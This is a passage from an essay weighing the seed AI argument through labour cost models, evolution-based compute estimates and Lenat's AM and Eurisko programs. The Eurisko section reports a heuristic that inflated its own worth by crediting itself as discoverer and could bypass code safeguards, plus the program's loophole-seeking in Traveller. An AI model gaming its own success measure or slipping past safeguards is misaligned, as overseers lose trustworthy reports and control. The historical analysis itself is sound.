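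| 5% | 150 | 285 | 435 | 2,565 |
| 25% | 750 | 225 | 975 | 2,025 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 150 | 1,650 | 1,350 |
| 90% | 2,700 | 30 | 2,730 | 270 |

The program is equally good at taking over in every row, but the saving falls from 86% to 9%. When s is 90%, even a program that needed no human help after the takeover would save only another 30 person-years.

The saving is (1 − s)(1 − h)D, so s and h affect it equally in the algebra. In practice it depends mostly on s, because people disagree about s far more than about h. Anyone who grants that the program will become a capable programmer also grants that h is fairly small. Nobody has measured s, and plausible values range from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent, depending on how capable a program must be before it can usefully improve itself. People also have to do the work counted in s before they can find out what h is.

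D cancels out when the two routes are compared as a ratio, but premise 1 still matters if writing a seed takes a fixed amount of labour. Suppose a seed takes 1,000 person-years whatever the size of the finished mind. If D is 3,000, s is a third, and the seed route takes 1,200 person-years, or 40% of the labour of direct programming. If D is 30,000, s is about 3%, and the seed route takes 3,900 person-years, or 13%. The harder a mind is to program by hand, the larger the share of labour a seed saves, provided that the seed doesn't get harder to write as well.

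### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the cost of computing. At Omohundro's prices, a person-year costs about $190,000, so saving 2,565 person-years is worth about $490 million. If the extra computing the program needs to improve itself costs more than that, the project saves labour but costs more money overall. When s is 90%, the limit is about $50 million. The omission matters in practice because neural networks take a great deal of computing to train.

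It also assumes that the first attempt works. Suppose a team can tell whether a seed works only after finishing it, and nine seeds fail before the tenth succeeds. If s is 5%, the ten seeds take 1,500 person-years and the whole project takes 1,785, still well below the 3,000 for direct programming. If s is 50%, a single failure brings the total to 3,150. A seed that takes little labour can therefore be worth trying even when most seeds fail. Direct programming can fail too, as Cyc did, and Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years includes no wasted work.

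Checking the program's work also takes labour. If people spend c hours checking each piece of work that would have taken them one hour to do, the saving is multiplied by (1 − c). With s at 5% and c at 0.5, the project takes about 1,720 person-years instead of 435. If c reaches 1, the saving disappears, however capable the program is.

Omohundro gave an example of how high c can go. About fifteen researchers and graduate students examined some thirty lines of code in a parallel programming language for roughly six months before one of them found a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in a certain order. He concluded that people shouldn't decide whether code is correct. He wanted programs to write code together with a proof that it meets its specification, since a computer can check a proof quickly.

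Proofs that a program meets its specification would remove much of the checking, but somebody would still have to write the specification. For sorting a list of numbers, this takes a line or two. Hall cites the computer scientist Lou Steinberg's suggestion that understanding a specification can require arbitrary knowledge of the real world, even when the specification is much simpler than the program. Nobody has a precise specification of good general reasoning, so proofs would not solve O'Regan's problem of where a self-improving program gets its standard of "optimal".

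## What the evolution of human intelligence shows

Premise 2 of the seed AI argument holds that evolution took so long to produce human intelligence because it designs blindly, so its timescale doesn't bind a designer that understands what it changes. ("Design" is only a convenient word here. Evolution has no aims, and variants that leave more offspring simply become more common.)

How long evolution took depends on where one starts counting, and the longest count starts with the first nerve cells. Cotra (2020) put these about 600 million years ago in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a forecast written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) rounded the time since then up to a billion years, to be safe, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper on what evolution can tell us about AI.

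A second count starts when the human and chimpanzee lines split, which Shulman and Bostrom put at about six million years ago. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky used a similar span, the five million years from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to modern humans. The shortest count covers only modern humans, who he thought had existed for 50,000 to 100,000 years.

The objection that premise 2 is meant to answer relies on the longest of the three counts. The second count is about 1% as long, and the third is less than 0.02% as long. Yudkowsky thought the third was too short for evolution to build any complex new part of the brain, though long enough to make an existing tendency stronger or weaker. If so, people developed farming, writing and computers with brains of nearly the same design, and the speed of human history is little evidence of how long it takes to design a mind.

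### How a blind designer works

The 2002 paper gives several reasons for treating evolution as a designer with no intelligence. They slow it down in different ways.

First, changes arise at random and at the lowest level, in single letters of DNA. A programmer working this way would change random characters in the receipt program's files without knowing which lines file the receipts.

Second, selection acts only on whole organisms. A mutation might give an animal a slightly better memory, but if the animal dies of a parasite, the mutation is lost. A programmer can test one part of a program separately to see whether it has improved.

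Third, evolution has no foresight. A new part has to be useful, or at least harmless, when it appears, because selection cannot keep it for what it will make possible later. An engineer, however, can lay an empty pipe under a road for a cable that will be needed in ten years.

Fourth, each generation allows only a limited amount of selection, which is divided among all the genes that vary. If most deaths in a population depend on resistance to disease, few can depend on intelligence.

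Finally, evolution can't make coordinated changes. Yudkowsky imagined an eye that needs five genes, each carried by 20% of the population. Only one individual in 3,125 would have all five, and most of its offspring wouldn't inherit the full set. Complex organs therefore have to evolve one gene at a time, and each new gene has to be useful alongside genes that nearly every member of the species already has.

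Yudkowsky's best example is the genetic code. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, called codons. There are 64 codons but only 21 meanings: the 20 amino acids from which cells build proteins, and a signal to stop. An engineer might assign some of the spare codons to new amino acids, which would allow new kinds of protein. But every codon already appears throughout the genome, so changing what one means would alter a huge number of proteins at once and almost certainly kill the organism. To avoid this, evolution would have to replace every affected codon with a synonym at the same moment, which Yudkowsky thought would take millions of simultaneous mutations. A programmer can make a similar change with one command that renames a function everywhere in a program.

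There are a few exceptions in biology. Human mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, read some codons differently, but they have very few genes of their own that such a change could disrupt. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that evolution can become better at producing useful variation. Some genes control the growth of large structures, so a small mutation can cause a large and orderly change. The rest of the body partly adjusts as it grows, so a mutation for longer legs doesn't need separate mutations for longer nerves.

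All this makes it plausible that an informed designer could have produced human intelligence in far less time than evolution took. It doesn't show how much less, because evolution may have been slow both for lack of foresight and because the problem is hard. A designer with foresight would still face the second difficulty.

### What blind search does well

In the same paper, Yudkowsky also wrote that evolution had probably put considerably more design effort into the simpler levels of the mind than a programming team of reasonable size could. He expected the brain to contain an "intimidatingly huge number of simple functional optimizations". For example, nerve cells support pattern recognition at a very low level, and simulating that support could take a very large amount of computing power.

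This affects the cost of a seed as well as the cost of hand programming. If a mind needs thousands of small refinements before it works at all, somebody has to supply them before the seed can start redesigning itself. Yudkowsky warned against assuming that such refinements are unnecessary. For example, he cited evidence that people also use the part of the brain that recognises faces, which an AI might seem not to need, to acquire very fine visual expertise of other kinds.

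In September 1998, the economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt in an exchange with Yudkowsky. He argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that is far from true, he concluded that AI must depend on many small insights. Yudkowsky replied that the central idea of general relativity takes two sentences to write down and years to understand. This is a fair answer about big insights, but it doesn't show that small ones are unimportant. If Hanson was right, evolution lost less by being unable to redesign whole systems, and an engineer's advantage over evolution is smaller than the genetic code suggests.

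In May 2000, Leitl wrote that an evolutionary process typically does much better than a human programmer on a problem of limited size. His example was chips that software can rewire. Evolutionary search produced circuits for these chips that were far more compact than a human design, although they were hard to understand. He admitted that the method did not yet scale to very complex tasks.

He wanted a project to use as few experts as possible and rely on evolution inside a computer, partly because human designers take decades to raise and train. He also said that evolution was the only general method known to have produced intelligence. But he had no method for evolving programs reliably. Most random changes to machine code make a program crash, so he proposed first evolving better ways of making changes, and repeating this for every new kind of hardware or code.

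In 1998 Yudkowsky took a position between the two. He wanted to use evolutionary search inside a seed AI, on parts small enough to allow a large breeding population. He doubted that anyone would have enough computing power to run a thousand evolving seed AIs before they had enough to build one that improved itself. This division of the work seems sensible, though each search would still need the outside standard of success that O'Regan had asked about.

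### The computing needed to replay evolution

Shulman and Bostrom quote an earlier argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec that evolution makes human-level AI look feasible. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that might follow. The first is that engineers could run an artificial evolution on a fast enough computer. The second is that if a blind process produced intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own.

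For the first argument, they estimated how much computing it would take. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to include other animals gives 10²⁵. Human brains hardly affect this figure, since before farming they contained fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total.

Simulating one second of a neuron's activity with a very simple model takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. More abstract models might take about 1 FLOP, and the most detailed ones about 10 billion. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer capable of between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because their inputs give about 10³⁴.

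The fastest computer at the time reached 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, so at that rate even 10³⁴ was about 120 years away.

Engineers could probably manage with much less computation than evolution used, because natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on other things, such as parasites and immune systems evolving against each other. Large brains also use energy and take a long time to mature, so in many environments a cleverer animal leaves fewer offspring. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, set gradually harder tests, and stop trying mutations that are always fatal. Shulman and Bostrom said that this might reduce the computation needed by five, ten or twenty-five factors of ten, "for aught we know", but they doubted that the reduction would be enough.

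Cotra used a similar calculation in 2020 to forecast transformative AI, AI that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold. She made six guesses about the computing needed to train it, each based on a fact about biology or on existing neural networks. Her "evolution anchor" assumes that human methods are about as efficient as natural selection, so training takes as much computing as all the animal brains in our evolutionary history performed.

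*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes the calculation in full. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor had about as much brain as a nematode, a tiny worm, which she estimated at 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at a time, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds for a run lasting one year, so they have to be converted to totals before they can be compared with this one. Their corrected lower figure comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP over the year, so the two estimates nearly agree. But both depend on rough guesses about how many small animals there are and how much computation their neurons do.

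At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which Cotra called optimistic for 2020, the computation in the evolution anchor would cost 10²⁴ dollars, about ten billion times the world's yearly economic output. She gave this anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

Sempere objected that 10⁴¹ is too low because it covers the brains but not their environment. Simulated neurons need something to respond to, just as a Go program needs a board. The environment might add little computation if it could be as crude as the video game Minecraft, which takes roughly 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, but it would add an enormous amount if it had to include a realistic planet. A reply to the forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor”* suggested that fairly simple games might be enough if the AI played them for an extremely long time.

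By a rough calculation, simulating crude worlds would add very little to the computing needed. A tenth of the computing that Cotra allowed for brains would run two trillion copies of Minecraft at once, or one for every 500 million worms. So the objection is serious only if intelligence needs a much richer world than Minecraft to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

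In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation the environment would require, but made little progress. They then estimated an upper limit by converting the energy the Earth receives from the Sun into computation. This gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at that of the whole body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. They described their report as an unpolished draft, so it only weakly supports Cotra's estimate.

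A different objection has more bearing on labour. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* points out that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. Without such a set, 10⁴¹ FLOP is not an upper limit on the computing needed, because more computing doesn't help a search through designs that don't include a general intelligence. Evolution started with DNA, cells and chemistry. A team replaying it would have to invent substitutes for them, which might be a large part of the work of programming a mind.

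According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's overall forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra expected better algorithms to make computing about 30% more effective each year, but the real gain was about 200%. The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but this discrepancy has little effect on its main finding.

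People who partly understood what they were changing tripled the value of each FLOP every year, which is some evidence for premise 2. At that rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of ten billion in 21 years. However, the saving was in computing, and it took a large research field to achieve. Yudkowsky had objected to Cotra's whole method because he expected a new kind of AI to make such calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten found that nothing so drastic had happened by 2026.

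### Whether evolution was lucky

Both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments assume that human-level intelligence was reasonably likely to evolve. We can't infer this from the fact that it did. Even if it evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it evolved on most planets. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

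Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers of some relevant kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. All such beings live where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth is no evidence of how easily it evolves. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is a reason to favour theories on which there are many observers. This makes it so much more probable that intelligence evolves easily that almost no biological evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom admit that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation, so it seems safer not to rely on it.

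Under the self-sampling assumption, the useful evidence comes from events that didn't have to happen for us to exist, such as the evolution of intelligence in octopuses. Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved considerable intelligence separately from us. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

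This makes it less likely that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal takes extraordinary luck, but the evidence has two gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the luck may have come earlier. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that further evolution could never bring to human level, just as a chess program can beat everyone at chess without being close to general intelligence.

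Timing provides another clue. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from Hanson, in which people try to pick five locks within an hour and we hear only about those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours. But among the successes, the hard locks all seem to take about the same time, because anyone slow on one of them ran out of time. The time left at the end is also about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

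The Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left. If the very improbable steps in our evolution were roughly that far apart, only a few could have happened in the planet's history. Hanson calculated that if there were seven, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as ours did. By the same reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that at most one such step happened in the six million years since our split from the chimpanzees.

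This evidence limits the number of improbable steps, but it can't show how improbable each one was. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the same timing that intelligence is probably rare. It took about four billion years to appear, close to the whole period in which the Earth can support life, and he thought this would be a strange coincidence if intelligence usually evolved quickly. Which steps were improbable matters for an AI project. Engineers can ignore the origin of life, even if it was the hardest step, because they already have computers, but they may have a serious problem if the hardest step was the neuron.

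### From chimpanzee to human

In *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue published in 2008, Yudkowsky imagined two observers arguing about the first humans before they had achieved much. The sceptic points out that humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and share 95% of their genome. Since nearly all the evolution that produced one brain also produced the other, the sceptic reasons, chimpanzees should be about 95% as good at exchanging ideas. That prediction is badly wrong, so a small amount of extra design must sometimes make a large difference to ability.

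Yudkowsky suggested several explanations, including a threshold in how thinking works, but didn't choose between them. When a reader asked how the dialogue was more than a surface analogy, he agreed that it wasn't and wrote that if it proved anything, "the debate would have just ended".

The extra design might be quite small. If selection can add one bit of useful information per generation, and a generation lasts twenty years, the human line would have gained 300,000 bits in six million years, or about 37 kilobytes. That is less than a fifth of the length of "Coding a Transhuman AI". The rate is only an assumption, and it may be far higher in a species that reproduces sexually. Even a short list of changes can be very hard to find.

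This is encouraging for anyone who already has a program as capable as a chimpanzee, but it may count against premise 3, that a program far simpler than a human mind can begin to improve itself usefully. If engineering effort were proportional to evolutionary time, 99% of the work would come before the human and chimpanzee lineages split. A seed that needed a chimpanzee's abilities would then take nearly as much work to build as the finished mind, and would save at most 1% of the labour.

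Yudkowsky answered in 2002 that designers don't have to follow evolution's order. Evolution built much complex machinery for seeing, moving and surviving before it produced general intelligence. A human team can plan for general intelligence from the start and begin with crude versions of the parts it needs. This is a good reason not to take the 99% literally. How much the team could leave out depends on how much of an animal's brain general intelligence uses, and Yudkowsky thought it used more than most AI researchers supposed.

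### The size of the genome

The size of the human genome limits how much innate design a mind can need, whereas the time evolution took does not. Human DNA has about three billion pairs of letters, and each pair carries two bits of information, for a total of about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky used this figure to argue that human-level AI is possible. If 750 megabytes of DNA can specify a system that learns and reasons, he argued, it would be odd if no amount of human design could.

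Six billion digits is six times Turing's guess of a billion. Writing that many would take about 16,000 person-years at his rate of work and about 9,000 at Omohundro's. Both figures are below the roughly 23,000 person-years that Windows Vista took, so length alone wouldn't make even this larger program too expensive to write.

The amount of design behind human intelligence could be much smaller than the whole genome. Large parts of the genome have nothing to do with the brain, and Cotra notes that a mouse has about as much DNA as a human. Genome size is therefore a poor predictor of an animal's intelligence.

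But the figure could also be misleadingly small. A genome works only inside a living cell, where chemistry folds the proteins and grows the tissues. DNA doesn't have to describe that chemistry, but a programmer who copied the genome's instructions into a computer would have to simulate or replace it. An adult mind also contains decades of learning, none of which is in the genome.

Cotra based another of her six guesses on this figure. She imagined a neural network that used about as much computing as a human brain but had only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. Training it would take around 3 × 10³³ FLOP, some thirty million times less than the evolution anchor. She doubted that researchers could design such a network quickly, because they would have to fit a brain's worth of behaviour into less than a millionth as many adjustable numbers as usual. She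 considered this a substantial step back towards ordinary programming. Researchers might have to work out how the genome builds a brain, or invent something equally good, so the saving in computing would require more human understanding.

### Fewer trials and more labour

Evolution shows that a blind process can be enough to produce human intelligence, at least on a lucky planet. An informed designer would need fewer trials than evolution did, but evolution doesn't show how much labour the designer would save, because its trials were organisms and took no human labour.

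An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a blind search for a circuit takes ten person-years to set up and runs a trillion trials, which cost $10 million at a thousandth of a cent each. A team of engineers finds an equally good circuit after a hundred trials, but needs 200 person-years of research into how such circuits work. The engineers have eliminated almost all the trials but used twenty times as much labour. At $190,000 per person-year, the rate in Omohundro's figures, they have also spent about three times as much money.

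Premise 2 can therefore be true without making a seed AI cheap. The premise is that understanding shortens the search, but people first have to acquire that understanding. Shulman and Bostrom found the same weakness in the argument that a problem evolution solved can't be extremely hard for engineers. That argument needs independent evidence that engineers are good at problems of this kind, and anyone with enough of that evidence wouldn't need to appeal to evolution.

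The seed AI argument could still hold if the program acquired the understanding itself. Evolution gives no example of this. In 1998 Yudkowsky contrasted humans, who were optimised by something else, with a seed AI, which optimises itself. In 2002 he wrote that fully recursive self-improvement had no analogue in any known natural process.

Evolution produced something much closer to Turing's child machine than to a seed AI. At most 750 megabytes of inherited instructions specify a baby's brain, and the child learns the rest over about twenty years without ever redesigning that brain. If this is a reason to expect a cheap route to human-level AI, it is at least as strong a reason to build a machine that learns as to build one that rewrites itself.

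## How capable a program must be before it can improve itself

A seed AI, unlike a child machine, has to change its own design, so the cost of building one depends on how much ability that takes. The starting threshold is the least ability a program needs before its changes to itself save more human work than they require. Premise 3 is that a program far simpler than a human mind can begin to improve itself usefully, which would mean that this threshold is low.

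The premise seems circular. A weak program understands too little of its own code to find much to improve. A program that understands its own design well may already be close to human level, and by then people have done most of the work it was meant to save them. In the cost model, s, the share of the work that people must do first, would then be close to 100%.

In 2002 Yudkowsky described a "chicken-and-egg limit" on using an AI's intelligence to help build the AI. He expected the young program to start by improving small parts of itself, using measures of success that the programmers supply. He also pointed out that a program able to invent and test new algorithms might still not improve on its programmers' work.

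He wrote that we have "no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is located", meaning the point after which a program can go on improving without help from people. He allowed that a program might reach it without general intelligence, since evolution produced minds without having one. This point is probably far above the starting threshold, and premise 3 requires only that the starting threshold be low. Several well-known arguments against self-improving programs are about open-ended improvement rather than the starting threshold.

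### AM and its short definitions

Lenat made the most instructive early attempt at a self-improving program before he started Cyc. In 1976 he built AM, which explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb that suggested what to try next and which results deserved attention. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight".

AM stored each mathematical concept as a short test written in the programming language Lisp. The test for a set of sets, for example, checked whether something was a set whose members were all sets. To generalise the concept, AM might replace "set" with "list" throughout. It then treated the new test as defining a concept, and might later look for examples and patterns. AM reached arithmetic, but Lenat warned against giving this much weight, because he had given AM a kind of collection that happened to suit arithmetic.

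This worked because common mathematical ideas are very short when written in Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another. Lenat later wrote that this made AM's success look much more like a fluke. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the tests grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's limit to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too.

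### Eurisko's rules about rules

That remedy became Eurisko. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* described how the program worked and what it had done in its first six years.

Eurisko stored each concept as a "unit", like a form with named slots. The unit for an energy gun in a war game, for example, had slots for the type of weapon, the damage it did, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The gun's worth started at 500 and fell to 100 after many simulated battles, because ships with enough armour were immune to it.

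Every heuristic was a unit too, so heuristics could change other heuristics just as they changed ideas about guns or numbers. In one case, Eurisko tried to generalise a heuristic that had succeeded many times. The heuristic applied only when several conditions all held, so Eurisko changed "and" to "or". The new version applied far more often but was useful no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against changing "and" to "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each of them only some chance of being followed, recorded how they did, and eventually kept two.

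This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, since a better rule for changing rules can improve later changes. It took years to get working. At first each heuristic had two slots, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and either might hold more than a page of code. Random changes to so much code almost always made the heuristic useless or worse. Lenat and his colleagues gradually divided the two slots into many specialised ones, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Changes then often gave sensible results again, as they had in AM.

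Eurisko could help change how it stored its knowledge once people had shown how. When the slot listing the parts of a circuit grew too long, for example, the program split it into separate slots for gates, wires and other components. But people had found the underlying problem, a mismatch between the way the program stored its knowledge and the changes it could make. Lenat concluded that keeping the two matched was even more necessary than finding new heuristics.

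Eurisko had modest success in finding new heuristics. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot, but no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory.

Eurisko did much worse with its own code. Lenat had stored the procedure that ran the whole program as units, so that Eurisko could rewrite it, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs". It had slightly more success with small details. Lisp has a fast test for whether two things are the same object and a slower one for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko found that the fast test was a special case of the slow one, and swapped them in parts of its code. Most of the swaps were useless or introduced errors, but a few were improvements.

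Eurisko succeeded in changing programs only where people had written them out as units. Each small piece of code in a unit had a known purpose and format, which gave Eurisko some guidance about which changes were sensible. Only about half of Eurisko's own functions had units. A program of limited intelligence can therefore redesign parts of itself if someone first describes those parts to it, which takes human labour. Yudkowsky later planned to do the same for Elisson, his seed AI, on a much larger scale.

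Eurisko also showed why a self-improving system needs a standard of success that it can't alter. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat eventually found that it was adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics had full access to the program's code and could bypass any safeguard written there, so Lenat had to protect a small part of the code from all changes.

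### Ninety-six small ships

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In one tournament, each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, so a single ship had about 10⁵⁰ possible designs, too many for anyone to search exhaustively. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to conclude that about 20 huge ships would be best.

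Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game and gave Eurisko a fleet much like that one. The program changed the fleet, simulated battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes, and tried to work out design rules from the results. It moved towards many small, slow ships with heavy armour and lots of missiles. In one simulation a tiny lifeboat survived round after round because nothing could hit it, so Eurisko made such a ship a standard part of the fleet.

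Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of them and 5 of the enemy's 20. After three more exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships and the enemy had one. In the final, Lenat explained that if he were losing, he could leave only the unhittable ship in front, repair the others behind it and start again. His opponent surrendered. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko designed a very different fleet, mostly fast ships with no armour, and won again in 1982.

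This was an impressive result, since nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament. But Eurisko mainly found loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat said little of this would apply to real ships.

Lenat also gave the program a great deal of help. It ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours he went through the results, removing heuristics he thought wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs, but Lenat sometimes spotted mistakes that would have wasted enormous amounts of its time.

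We can't tell whether Eurisko saved any labour. The 146 units took up about 70 pages, but nobody recorded how long the reviews took or how long the other players worked on their fleets. The starting threshold depends on how much human work a program saves, so finding designs that people had missed doesn't put Eurisko above it.

Traveller was also an unusually suitable problem. Lenat advised choosing fields that people had hardly explored and where a program could run or simulate its own experiments. A simulated fleet battle has a clear winner within half an hour, but there is no comparable test of whether a change makes a mind better at reasoning. Success at designing fleets is therefore weak evidence of an ability to design minds.

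Later judgements of the two programs were mixed. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) wrote that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines very close, but this promise "was not borne out". He credited Lenat with trying to explain the failure, which he considered unusual in AI research. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Yudkowsky thought that the results might be mildly exaggerated but that the field had been wrong to drop the method. He guessed that other researchers didn't reuse it because Eurisko's code was not public and its design was too complex to rebuild in an afternoon.

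### The bootstrap fallacy

AM and Eurisko are the usual examples of what AI researchers came to call the bootstrap fallacy. Supporters of this idea, which Hall reviewed in 2007, hold that no machine can go on improving itself without limit, because every program built to do so has stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Hall agreed that this was true of the programs built so far, but asked whether it had to be true of all programs, or whether some level of ability is "universal", meaning that a system at that level can improve itself without limit.

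Animals provide one argument against universality. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but the ideas they can form are clearly limited. Chimpanzees will never build an AI even as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Human learning also slows after childhood, and nobody has achieved runaway growth in intelligence through self-improvement. This supports a threshold somewhere above chimpanzee intelligence for building a mind from scratch. It is weaker evidence about a program that starts with a working design it can edit, since no animal has one.

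Self-improvement has been a goal of AI research from the start. It was one of the seven topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. According to Hall, researchers spent the next fifty years building programs that learned from experience but only within a fixed subject, and general programs that "learned" only when someone programmed them. Research on programs that write programs was strong until about 1980 but had nearly disappeared by 2007. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, survived but hit the same limit on complexity as AM. These failures are good evidence that the problem was hard. But Hall also estimated that only the ten or so most powerful supercomputers of 2007 could run a human-level AI, so nearly all the failed programs ran on computers far too weak for them to have succeeded fully.

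A more theoretical argument is that any learner fast enough to be useful would be too narrow to be universal. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others before it has seen any evidence. For example, a learner shown 2, 4, 6 can't predict the next number unless it prefers some patterns to others. Strong preferences make learning faster, but they also make the learner narrower and more likely to get stuck on a poor answer. The argument works only if the learner's preferences never change, and a system that redesigns itself might change them.

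### Why Hall wanted a community of scientists

Hall took the opposite view. He noted that mathematicians have defined an ideal method of prediction, called Solomonoff induction, that can find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but there seems to be no barrier to better and better approximations. He concluded that no one could prove that learning must stop at some fixed level. His argument doesn't show how to build a learner or how much computation the better approximations would need.

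Hall also compared AM with evolution. Both search for useful variations and add them to what they already have, which makes the next search larger. If that always led to a standstill, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall thought evolution must have a way of keeping the search manageable as organisms become more complex, one that programmers could probably adapt. But evolution also ran vastly more trials than AM, which may explain part of the difference.

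His favourite example was science. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and die, but he saw no sign of an upper bound on what the scientific community can learn. It has repeatedly replaced its most basic ideas, including some that seem to be built into human brains, such as the difference between up and down. A few centuries of progress can't show that there is no bound, but they do show that a group can get past limits that would stop its individual members.

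This was also Hall's answer to the argument from inductive bias. Even a brilliant individual may become too set in his ways to notice a better idea. Different scientists have different biases, so the community can try many of them and keep the ones that fit some part of reality.

Hall suggested that the average person may be just below universality. He said that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and noted that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. He thought a fast machine with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. These numbers are not very persuasive, as Hall partly acknowledged by noting that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. He concluded that AIs must reach the level of research scientists, and that there must be a community of them, before self-improvement can continue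 without limit.

If people have to reach that level without the program's help, self-improvement has no labour left to save and the seed AI argument fails. Hall expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which would make the problem worse. That forecast now looks wrong, because AI systems became useful programmers while still well below human level at much other work.

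But Hall's threshold is for improvement without limit, and a program that keeps getting stuck can still save labour if people can get it going again without much work. Suppose, as before, that programming a mind by hand would take 10,000 person-years and that writing the seed takes 1,000. The program gets stuck after every 300 person-years of work it does, and people must do 100 before it can continue. People then do a quarter of the remaining 9,000, which brings their total to 3,250 person-years. If they instead have to do 300 for every 100 that the program does, their total is 7,750. Hall's argument gives a reason to expect many interruptions, but doesn't show how much work each would take.

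The need for a community would also add less labour than it seems to, because people have to write the program only once and can then run many copies. The extra cost is in computing. Hall estimated that in 2007 a community of a hundred would have needed more suitable supercomputers than existed, but he also expected the same money to buy a thousand times as much speed ten years after the first human-level AI. The copies would also have to differ, because a hundred identical programs would have the same biases and might all get stuck in the same place.

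Hall's best example, like the evolution of human intelligence, fits a child machine better than a seed AI, because scientists have made their progress without redesigning their brains.

### Von Neumann's complexity barrier

The mathematician John von Neumann proposed a similar threshold for machines that build other machines much earlier, in work published in 1966, after his death. A factory is normally far more complicated than anything it makes, and von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity would likewise build only machines simpler than themselves. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he described a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above it, machines could build others more complex and more capable than themselves, and the process could become explosive.

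According to Hall, von Neumann was looking for machines that could get past this "complexity barrier" when he began to study self-reproduction. His solution was a machine that can build anything from a suitable description. Given a description of itself, it builds a copy of itself and then copies the description for the new machine to use. Because the machine uses the description first as instructions and then as text to copy, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

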